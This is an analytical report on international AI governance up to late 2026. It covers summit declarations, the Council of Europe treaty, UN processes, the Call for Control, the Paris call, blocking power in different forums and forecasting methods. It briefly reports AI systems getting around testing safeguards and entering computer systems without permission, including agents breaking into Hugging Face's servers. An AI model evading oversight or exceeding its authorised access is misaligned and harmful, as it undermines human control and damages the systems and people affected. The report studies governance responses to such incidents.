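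| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | Protect human rights and democracy when using AI | A treaty that states join one by one | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Develop shared risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
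| UN resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Create a scientific panel and a yearly Dialogue | Consensus of the General Assembly | No objection | No objection | No objection from members | No objection | No objection |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Test models, report incidents, explore a new institution | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Commission only | No | No |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Build a common testing framework and early warning | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 other organisations | No | No | No | No | No |

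### The summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly reported that 28 governments and the EU backed its declaration. They warned of catastrophic harm and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns, according to the UK government. BusinessLIVE (2023) says their agenda was to identify shared risks and build policies across countries to reduce them, and notes that a Chinese vice-minister had never before joined a Western effort of this kind.

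Not everyone there wanted China to attend. Michael Kratsios, now Trump's science adviser and then an executive at Scale AI, said he was "extremely disappointed" that Britain had included the Chinese government and that it was a mistake to expect China to keep its word (Data Center Knowledge, *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks*). He therefore distrusted China almost three years before the incidents of 2026.

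On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. China and India are not listed, but the governments were selected, so their absence does not prove that they rejected testing.

Six months later, ministers in Seoul promised to identify the point at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, 27 governments and the EU signed. India was among them, but China was not. The UK government announced that leaders in Seoul had also agreed to link their safety institutes, which would share information about models and monitor incidents.

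The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was more about investment and access. Signatories of its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) wanted wider access to AI and less concentrated markets. Reports differ on how many signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 countries, matching the list of names at the summit. Climate Action counts 61 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories of all kinds. Late additions probably explain most of the gap.

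The United States and Britain both declined to endorse the statement, apparently for different reasons. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate explanation, but Vice President JD Vance had warned in his speech against excessive regulation. A British spokesperson complained that the text was not practical enough and had too little on global governance. If those were their real reasons, the United States was worried about too much regulation, while Britain wanted a stronger statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation voted to endorse the statement.

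The summit theme changed again in New Delhi in February 2026, where India tried to give the Global South a larger voice. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects the 2027 summit in Switzerland to return to safety and security. Many of the same governments attend these summits, so the themes probably change more because of the host than because governments suddenly fear different things. A summit declaration may therefore mostly reflect the host's priorities rather than its signatories' worries.

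### A treaty with a way out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI on 17 May 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not apply to AI for national security. Each state can apply the treaty's obligations to companies directly or take other measures of its own.

Javadi writes in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the United States and its non-European allies wanted each country to choose whether to apply the treaty to private companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order had placed duties on federal agencies, and his negotiators wanted the treaty to allow a similar approach. Javadi thinks the Americans might otherwise have left the negotiations. The EU gave way, even though its own AI Act covers private companies and gives member states no such choice.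 The United States, Britain and the EU all signed in September 2024.

This coalition formed more around shared legal values than around a shared fear of frontier AI. An escaped model could harm any country, regardless of its human rights record, and the national security exemption excludes some of the uses that rivals fear most.

### The United Nations

The General Assembly's August 2025 resolution creating the scientific panel had the widest support of any text in the table, because no member objected. But not every government accepted the list of the panel's 40 members, so the Assembly took a recorded vote on it in 2026.

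The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits the G77's complaint that it has been excluded. The ranking covers only participants in the consultations, but it suggests that the widest coalition in AI diplomacy wants help building and using AI more than restraints on it.

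Oweke says these governments prefer the UN because many of them feel that rich countries wrote the rules on tax and debt without them, and that such rules are painful to correct later. They want a say in AI rules before they depend on technology and standards that others designed. Oweke represented the G77 in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows its case well but is not a neutral judge of it.

The United States and the European Union presented different priorities in Geneva. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, for the European Commission, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence. According to their report, the United States held roughly 75 percent of the computing power among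 the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China held 15 percent.

The Geneva meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) expects it to help most with technical matters. Costa Rica, for example, suggested that willing countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House does not think the approach can bind the United States or China.

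The Dialogue's current mandate includes only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its conclusions will feed into a review. Oweke writes that members could start negotiating a legal instrument at that review or end the UN's work on AI.

### The Call for Control, clause by clause

On 21 September 2026, Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb published the appeal that Australia and others joined. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), begins with recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission, and then makes three requests.

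The leaders first asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked companies, not governments, to make the tests mandatory, so a country without a testing law could sign without changing its rules. They also didn't define who counts as qualified or how much access is enough, and Britain's loss of access to new American models shows that governments can disagree about both.

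Next, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Including regional organisations allows the EU to take part. The leaders also say that countries in every region should have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. This addresses the concerns of countries that fear exclusion, although nobody pledged money for the capacity.

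The last and boldest clause is that UN members should "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison makes the proposal sound stronger than it is, because nuclear inspectors check whether states are keeping specific promises, and the Call contains no promise about development. If a model crossed a threshold, states would meet, but the leaders did not say where the threshold should be or what the meeting could decide.

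The Call touches on six of the eight measures governments have been discussing: incident alerts, shared testing, common standards, mandatory testing, thresholds and an oversight body. It omits export controls and limits on development. It creates no agency and no compulsory testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate both (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

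Stubb was flexible about the final clause. He told Politico that he would prefer an atomic-agency model inside the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays the interview, interprets the remark about rejection as a reference to Trump. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's presidency, would take up the subject.

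Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres welcomed the Call the same day. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that enforcement would be faster, but it would do less for Kenya or Singapore, which cannot enforce American law and have little leverage over American companies.

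### Who signed the Call

Twenty countries signed, though some reports gave the figure as 22, which is the number of people who signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives the number of countries as 20.

| Region | Signatory countries |
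|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada |

Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed in their own names, so von der Leyen's signature suggests more European unity than the list does. France, Italy and Poland were not among them. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* notes that the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain were also absent.

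Støre and Stubb gathered supporters quickly, partly through personal contacts. Støre said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account, also reports that Emmanuel Macron's government was asking the Security Council to focus on AI at about the same time, so France cared about the subject even though it did not sign. Six of the 20 countries are Nordic or Baltic, as one would expect if a Norwegian and a Finn began with the leaders they knew best.

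According to the same account, the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI and do not host its leading developers. These countries resemble the pushers in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme. But Italy and Poland did not sign the Call, although they have no leading frontier developer either. The United Arab Emirates signed despite its investment in data centres, perhaps because the Call would not limit what those data centres may do.

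### October and November

In October, leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about the Call, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul. That was 11 more than the earlier 20, but the additional countries had not necessarily signed. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, attended and supported human oversight, high safety standards and clear rules against misuse. He was mainly concerned about cyberattacks and disinformation, and offered Romanian expertise to working groups on specific topics. Støre said the participants agreed that governments could not ignore warnings about AI. Experts from interested countries were then to study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

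On 9 November, Macron gathered about 50 participants for another meeting, partly by video. The leaders of eight other countries took part: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Scott Bessent represented the United States. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes as a continuation of talks with company executives at the G7 summit in June.

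Fewer countries signed than attended. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. Hugging Face also signed, four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers. Four other organisations signed, including the research group LawZero.

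The companies agreed to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Together they would build a common evaluation framework covering both misuse and loss of control, and publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository. The framework draws on the network of government testing institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit.

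The French announcement contained no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit reports that nobody has explained how signatories would enforce the commitments and that Google and Meta did not sign. Both companies had joined the Bletchley testing statement three years earlier, so the group of cooperating companies has changed, as has the group of governments.

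Those who attended without signing are harder to assign to a coalition. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that countries might monitor models in different ways. Andy Burnham offered the help of Britain's AI Security Institute and repeated his plans for the G20. Britain's hope of brokering a G20 text gives it some reason not to commit to someone else's first. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* also reports that the EU had no official representative there, although it makes many of the rules that European developers must follow.

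### Which states recur, and which move

The smallest recurring group is Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which signed both the September and November calls. The November call came within seven weeks of the first and added only one country, France, although the two calls may have deepened cooperation among the others and brought in companies.

Of the 20 governments that asked for a new institution in the 2026 Call, ten had signed the Bletchley Declaration and ten, including Norway and Finland, had not. Only four of the ten countries that promised in 2023 to work with companies on testing signed the Call: Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not.

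Canada is the only country that signed all six summit declarations and leaders' appeals in the table. It is a middle power with its own AI industry, which may be why texts aimed at users and texts aimed at developers both suit it.

Britain's position has changed the most. It hosted Bletchley, co-hosted Seoul and signed the Council of Europe's treaty, but it has signed none of the three leaders' texts since then. The American position changed at the same time, after Trump returned to office in January 2025. China endorsed the broad texts of 2023 and 2025 and let the UN resolution pass, but it avoided the texts on testing and thresholds. India has followed a similar pattern, except that it signed in Seoul.

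Washington and Beijing have also been building their own groups. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunities at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Three weeks later, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO. Some members of the American group have still asked for limits that Washington dislikes. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, and the three countries and the European Commission backed the Call in September.

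### A shared threat or a shared text?

Some of the Call's supporters appear to share a fear of losing control of AI. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published five days before the launch, Støre explained his calls to other leaders by arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He gave this explanation before there was a list of signatories to defend, so it is fairly good evidence of his motive. At the UN, Singapore's foreign minister also raised loss of control.

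Other participants emphasised different dangers. Romania worried about cyberattacks and disinformation. Australia had just learned that OpenAI had waited to report a breach. Norway and Canada shared a second concern, dependence on foreign technology. They had agreed in March to explore reducing it together, according to the Prime Minister of Canada, and the same agreement covered safe frontier models.

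The Call can hold these governments together because it offers each of them something. Incident reports would help Australia, evaluation capacity would help Kenya, and a universal institution would give Singapore a seat. They might agree much less if they had to choose which of these to fund first. On present evidence, they share a text and overlapping fears. Loss of control was the most common fear among the leaders who gave reasons.

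Pax Silica and WAICO depend even less on one shared threat. Some experts at a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to American models after Washington's order against Fable 5. If so, some states joined partly because they feared what the United States, the group's leader, might do. That is closer to what Walt called bandwagoning than to an alliance against China. Participants were also sceptical of WAICO, whose members are mostly large emerging economies, and some considered it more a display than a commitment. The summary includes no views from Chinese officials or WAICO members.

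### Do weaker demands bring wider support?

The largest numbers do belong to the mildest texts. One plausible order, from least to most demanding, is the UN resolution, the 2025 Paris statement, the Bletchley Declaration, the testing statement, the Seoul ministerial statement, the November Paris call and the Call for Control. This leaves out the Council of Europe's treaty, which states join by a slower process. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings match:

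rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

Here *n* is the number of texts, and a result of 1 would mean every step up in demands came with a fall in support. Counting only countries, the seven texts give a correlation of about 0.82. Without the UN resolution, which states could support by staying silent, it drops to 0.71, a value that could fairly easily arise by chance with six texts. The ranking of demands is also a judgement made with knowledge of how many countries signed.

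The size of the coalitions depended partly on who was invited. Ten countries backed testing in 2023, partly because only a small group met to discuss it. The November call asked governments for no new institution and no thresholds, yet it attracted six countries, compared with 20 for the Call for Control. Støre and Stubb had sought support around the world, while Macron's meeting included the leaders of only nine countries. A fair test of how a text's strength affects support would offer the same governments a strong and a weak version of it.

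The Council of Europe's treaty comes closest to testing whether weaker demands win support, because negotiators changed the text while the same governments were taking part. If Javadi is right, letting governments choose how to cover private companies kept the United States in the talks. The weaker demands did win US support, but they also let American companies escape some of the treaty's direct obligations.

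They have not won over the Trump administration in the same way. The November call was voluntary, had no penalties and already had the support of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Little in it conflicted with the administration's voluntary approach, and Bessent attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign, although it had signed a binding treaty under Biden. The change of government explains that difference better than the strength of the texts does, and probably also explains why the United States refused the mild Paris statement of 2025 only 15 months after signing at Bletchley.

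## Who can block an agreement, and how?

The United States joined neither of the leaders' appeals of autumn 2026, but it could not stop other governments from publishing them. A government can defeat a proposed rule in two ways. It can block adoption if the forum gives it a veto or if it can gather enough votes. It can also refuse to join after others adopt the rule, which works only if the rule depends on its cooperation.

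Who can block an agreement depends on how the forum makes decisions. Where states decide by consensus, any state can block it, however small. When the General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority and all 193 members vote for or against, 65 votes against are enough. A single member can still insist on a recorded vote, as the United States did over the UN's scientific panel, but this records the disagreement without blocking adoption.

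Far fewer states can defeat a rule by staying outside it. If Jamaica ignored a cap on frontier training runs, the cap would work just as well, because nobody trains frontier models there.

### Why staying outside depends on chips, computing power and models

A rule on frontier AI has to cover both the companies that build the models and the computers they use. A government whose companies own the leading models can prevent foreign evaluators from accessing them, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in September. A government that hosts many data centres can refuse to admit inspectors. By the UN panel's figures, a cap would cover at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers if the United States stayed out, and about a tenth if China did too.

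Some other states share this power because of their role in supplying chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan and the Netherlands could make a cap ineffective by staying outside it and continuing to sell, or they could join and penalize countries that stayed out by refusing to supply them. Cutting off supplies works slowly, though, because a country can keep using the chips it already has.

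How much damage an outsider does also depends on the measure.

| Measure | What would still work if the leading developers' government stayed outside |
|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Members could warn each other, but might not hear about the leaders' accidents |
| Common standards | Most of the benefits to members, and the leaders' companies might comply in order to sell to them |
| Mandatory testing before release | Tests of models sold in members' countries, but not of models that developers use only internally |
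| Verified limits on development | Very little |

More states may become able to block an agreement over time. As better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability, a country that could safely be left out of a limit today might be able to defeat it in a few years.

### A worked example

Suppose six states are negotiating a limit on frontier AI, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (strict limits). The status quo is 2. Each state minds equal distances from its ideal point equally, so it accepts a text only if the text is at least as close to its ideal point as the status quo is. State A's ideal point is 3, one step from the status quo. It will therefore accept a text up to one step away on the other side, at 4, and nothing stricter. In general:

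strictest text a state accepts = 2 × ideal point − status quo

| State | Ideal point | Strictest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 10 |
| E | 7 | 10 |
| F | 8 | 10 |

The formula gives 12 and 14 for E and F, but the scale stops at 10.

Under consensus, the six states cannot agree on anything stricter than 4, and they may settle lower because A prefers 3. A two-thirds vote needs four states, so C, D, E and F could pass a text as strict as 8. A club of every state except A, deciding by consensus, could agree on a text as strict as 6, the most B accepts.

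The two-thirds vote seems to produce the strictest rule, but a state that votes against a treaty can also refuse to join it. Suppose that outsiders stay at 2. A rough measure of the effect is then the average limit, weighted by each state's share of frontier computing power:

effective limit = outsiders' share × 2 + members' share × agreed limit

The table compares a world in which A leads the technology with one in which it is a minor player. The other five states divide the remaining computing power equally.

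| Procedure | Text | Outside | Effective limit if A has 75% | Effective limit if A has 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 4 | Nobody | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Two-thirds vote | 8 | A and B | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Club without A | 6 | A | 3.0 | 5.6 |

The others do better by going ahead without A if it is a minor player, but if A leads, a weak text that includes it achieves more than a strong one that doesn't. A club without A does better than a consensus text at 4 only when A has less than half of the computing power. But if A can hold out for its preferred result, 3, including it is no better than the club even when A has 75 percent.

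The averages make sense for harms that grow with the total amount of AI development, such as a gradual rise in cyberattacks, but they understate the risk of a single catastrophic accident. If A can build a model capable of causing one, it doesn't help much that the other five are careful. The example also assumes that the members of a club want the same limit whether or not A joins. Some might want a looser limit if they feared falling further behind A.

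### Two texts that survived opposition

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how Russia and Iran repeatedly tried to obstruct UNESCO's talks on a recommendation on AI ethics. Experts had written a first draft, which governments then negotiated. The main dispute was over how much authority states should keep. Russia, Iran and some others defended national control, while a mostly Western group of countries wanted more international cooperation. UNESCO's members nevertheless adopted the recommendation in 2021.

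UNESCO's constitution helps explain why obstruction failed. A simple majority can adopt a recommendation, so Russia and Iran could delay the text but had no veto. Recommendations are also not binding, which made it easier for objectors to let this one pass. Neither country has a leading frontier developer, so neither could have weakened the text much by ignoring it. The United States could have weakened it more, but it was only an observer, having left UNESCO in 2018.

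In June 2017, a UN group of 25 government experts failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. Western governments wanted the group's report to affirm that states may defend themselves and take countermeasures. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The group worked by consensus, so it issued no report. Governments then created two more forums for the talks.

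The following year, the General Assembly voted to create two bodies on almost the same subject. The United States sponsored another small group of experts, and Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member. Both reached consensus in 2021, and in 2025 members agreed to a single permanent forum. Neither track produced a binding treaty on state behaviour in cyberspace. The duplicate meetings burdened small foreign ministries, although the open group gave many of them a seat for the first time.

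The cyber case shows the limits of a veto over a report. An expert could stop his own group from publishing anything, but the Assembly could still start another group, though it could not make that group agree.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. Some do not use AI at all (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), and few depend on frontier models. They are still the best recent comparison for frontier AI, because governments have tried to regulate them in several forums with different procedures, and the countries that make them have a great deal to lose from regulation.

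The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Before their Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, experts had agreed on what rules might contain, but not on whether they should be binding. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the conference to start negotiations.

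The conference ended on 21 November with a much weaker decision. States have two years to develop an instrument, and experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The parties agreed on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

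Russia slowed the conference down by objecting to its rules of procedure. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that the objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, which left negotiators arguing over a handful of words through the last night. This tactic works well under consensus because, as the deadline approaches, the other countries have to choose between a weak text and none. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

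Reuters also names the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules, so the conference might have failed to agree on a treaty even if Russia had dropped its objections. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's account, diplomats told the newspaper that the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept, while the Russians did not act in good faith. But the Americans had already helped to weaken the draft. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments at a meeting in September and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

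The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi had that same week discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. This is a second American account of the talks in Shenzhen and does not amount to Chinese confirmation. The United States still avoided committing to a binding treaty, which suggests that a shared concern may do little to secure an agreement.

The positions of other states are less clear. Antena 3 lists China and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but a country can support a proposal at no risk when it is confident that someone else will block it. Reports about France and Germany conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post that also relays the Guardian, reports that on 22 October both joined a group of 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate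 leading to a draft protocol. Antena 3 lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The two countries may have changed position, or one of the summaries may be wrong.

Reuters counted around 100 countries in favor of binding rules. If the CCW's 128 parties could decide by a two-thirds vote, a binding mandate would probably have passed, since it would have needed only 86 votes. The United States, Russia and Israel might not have signed the resulting treaty.

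### The same dispute in other forums

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Between 156 and 164 states have voted yes each time, including the United States in 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the latest total, from October 2026. The Red Cross reads that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, but only about 100 countries backed binding rules in Geneva. The gap is partly because the Assembly has 65 more members than the CCW, and probably also because some governments support a recommendation but hesitate over a treaty.

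Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in 2023, while China, Israel and six others abstained, according to Computer Weekly. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records Russia's complaint that the resolution sought to undermine the CCW. Russia had a good reason to defend the CCW because it has a veto there but not in the General Assembly.

A large majority also means less when it excludes the states that matter most. The First Committee passed a resolution on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons with 115 votes, but the United States and other nuclear-armed states were among the eight opponents, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. Most of the states that voted in favor have no nuclear weapons.

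Like the general AI summits, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) give nobody a veto. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the countries attending endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

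| Forum in 2026 | How it decides | Result | Position of the leading military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW Review Conference, November | Consensus of 128 parties | Two more years to develop an instrument, which may not be binding | Inside, with a veto over the final text |
| General Assembly's First Committee, October | Majority vote | 163 votes for a resolution | Free to ignore it |
| REAIM summit, February | Each government chooses | A non-binding declaration | United States and China outside |

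### Weaker wording

When a state blocks an agreement, the easiest response for negotiators is to ask for less. Natorski describes an early example from the OECD, where a South Korean chair guided experts towards AI principles that the United States could accept. By 2024 the principles had 47 adherents, including nine non-members.

Weaker wording is easiest to justify when the objector leads in the technology. In the worked example, a text at 4 that includes the leader does more than a text at 6 without it. A modest agreement can also create routines, such as regular meetings between testing agencies, that make the next step easier. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made a similar point about Geneva when she said that a binding instrument was still possible.

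However, the leading state may never accept the next step. Any outcome of the Geneva process also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it again in 2028. Delay is especially harmful if the technology spreads in the meantime. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Developers can release several generations of frontier AI models in two years.

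### Side payments

Supporters can also pay an objector to agree. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals created a fund to help developing countries replace them, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards.

In the worked example, moving from 4 to 6 would leave A and B each two steps further from their ideal points, and D, E and F each two steps closer to theirs. C would be indifferent. If a step is worth the same to everyone, the three winners gain 6 units in total and could compensate A and B with 4. But if A minds each step more than twice as much as the others do, the winners' total gain is too small to compensate both A and B.

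A technology leader probably minds a limit more than other states do. The United States already has the money and computing power that other countries might want in return for accepting a limit, so foreign governments would have to offer something else, such as access to their markets or help against Chinese theft of models. China would be easier to compensate because it wants advanced chips, which Washington could offer, but the chips would also make China better able to break the agreement. Offering compensation also encourages other states to object, or to exaggerate their objections, in the hope of being compensated too.

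### Moving to another forum

Supporters of an agreement who face a veto in one forum can take their text to another that has none. The CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian, though it did adopt a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions left the CCW and completed their own treaty in 2008. The campaign against autonomous weapons has also begun to move to other forums. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes a 2024 resolution that set up talks in New York open to every state. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW.

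Moving the talks elsewhere lets the majority write the treaty it wants, and that treaty may influence even countries that reject it. The United States never joined the cluster munitions ban, but Textron, the last US manufacturer of the weapons, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. Frontier AI companies might also be sensitive to foreign opinion, since they have customers worldwide.

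The United States, which never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, kept its stocks and sent some to Ukraine in 2023. The treaty's influence was weakest when a non-member thought it needed the weapon. A government that believes superintelligence will decide its survival is unlikely to give it up just because most of the UN General Assembly disapproves.

States can keep a treaty from entering into force even after it gets around a veto, as the ban on nuclear testing shows. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it, including India and the United States, and thirty years later several still haven't. Most nuclear powers have stopped testing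 anyway, so the treaty has probably helped to establish a norm, but it has no legal force against a government that decides to resume testing.

### Starting without the objector

A smaller group can begin with measures that work among its own members. According to Natorski, a few like-minded countries usually launch an initiative and add others later. An American declaration on responsible military use of AI grew this way, from 47 countries in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024.

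If the country that objects leads in frontier AI, a club of other countries can still train evaluators, agree on test methods and require tests of any model sold to their citizens. The leading country's companies may then prefer one foreign standard to many, and may lobby their own government to join. The club would also have working procedures ready if an accident or an election led that country to reconsider.

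A limit on development is much harder to start this way, because the members would restrain themselves while the leader pulled further ahead, and their companies might move training runs to its territory. The members could instead agree on a limit now that takes effect only once they account for enough of the world's frontier development. The Paris climate agreement used a similar condition, entering into force after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined.

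The threshold would determine who had a veto. On the UN panel's figures, any threshold above 25 percent of computing power would require American membership. China alone could prevent a limit from taking effect only if the threshold were above 85 percent. A threshold below 25 percent would remove both vetoes, but the limit could then take effect without covering most frontier development.

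## How well do these methods predict agreement, coalitions and blocking?

Negotiators who choose a forum or write a membership threshold into a treaty are guessing which states will join and which will object. Maps of national positions and models of bargaining are supposed to improve those guesses. Few people have tested these methods on AI, so most of the evidence about their accuracy comes from EU legislation and climate talks.

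### Three forecasts and their baselines

An analyst might correctly predict that governments will adopt a text and still be wrong about who will support it. Each kind of forecast therefore needs its own test and a simple baseline for comparison.

| Forecast | Question | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Will governments adopt a text by a set date, and how strict will it be? | The forum does what it did last time, and the text lands in the middle of the range under discussion |
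| Coalition | Which states will join? | Every state repeats its last position |
| Blocking | Will a state stop the text or make it ineffective? | States that opposed the last comparable text, and have the power to block this one, will block it |

Baseline predictions take almost no effort to make and can be hard to beat. At its launch, 20 of the UN's 193 members signed the Call for Control. An analyst who predicted that no country would sign would have been correct for roughly 90 percent of members but would have identified none of the signatories.

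Forecasters also have to decide beforehand what to count. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of countries behind the Call at 21 instead of 20. The Call remains open to new signatories, so a forecast of its size also needs a date.

The usual measure for forecasts given as probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

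The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives Britain an 80 percent chance of signing a text scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if Britain signs, and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than 0.25 has done worse than someone who gives every event even odds.

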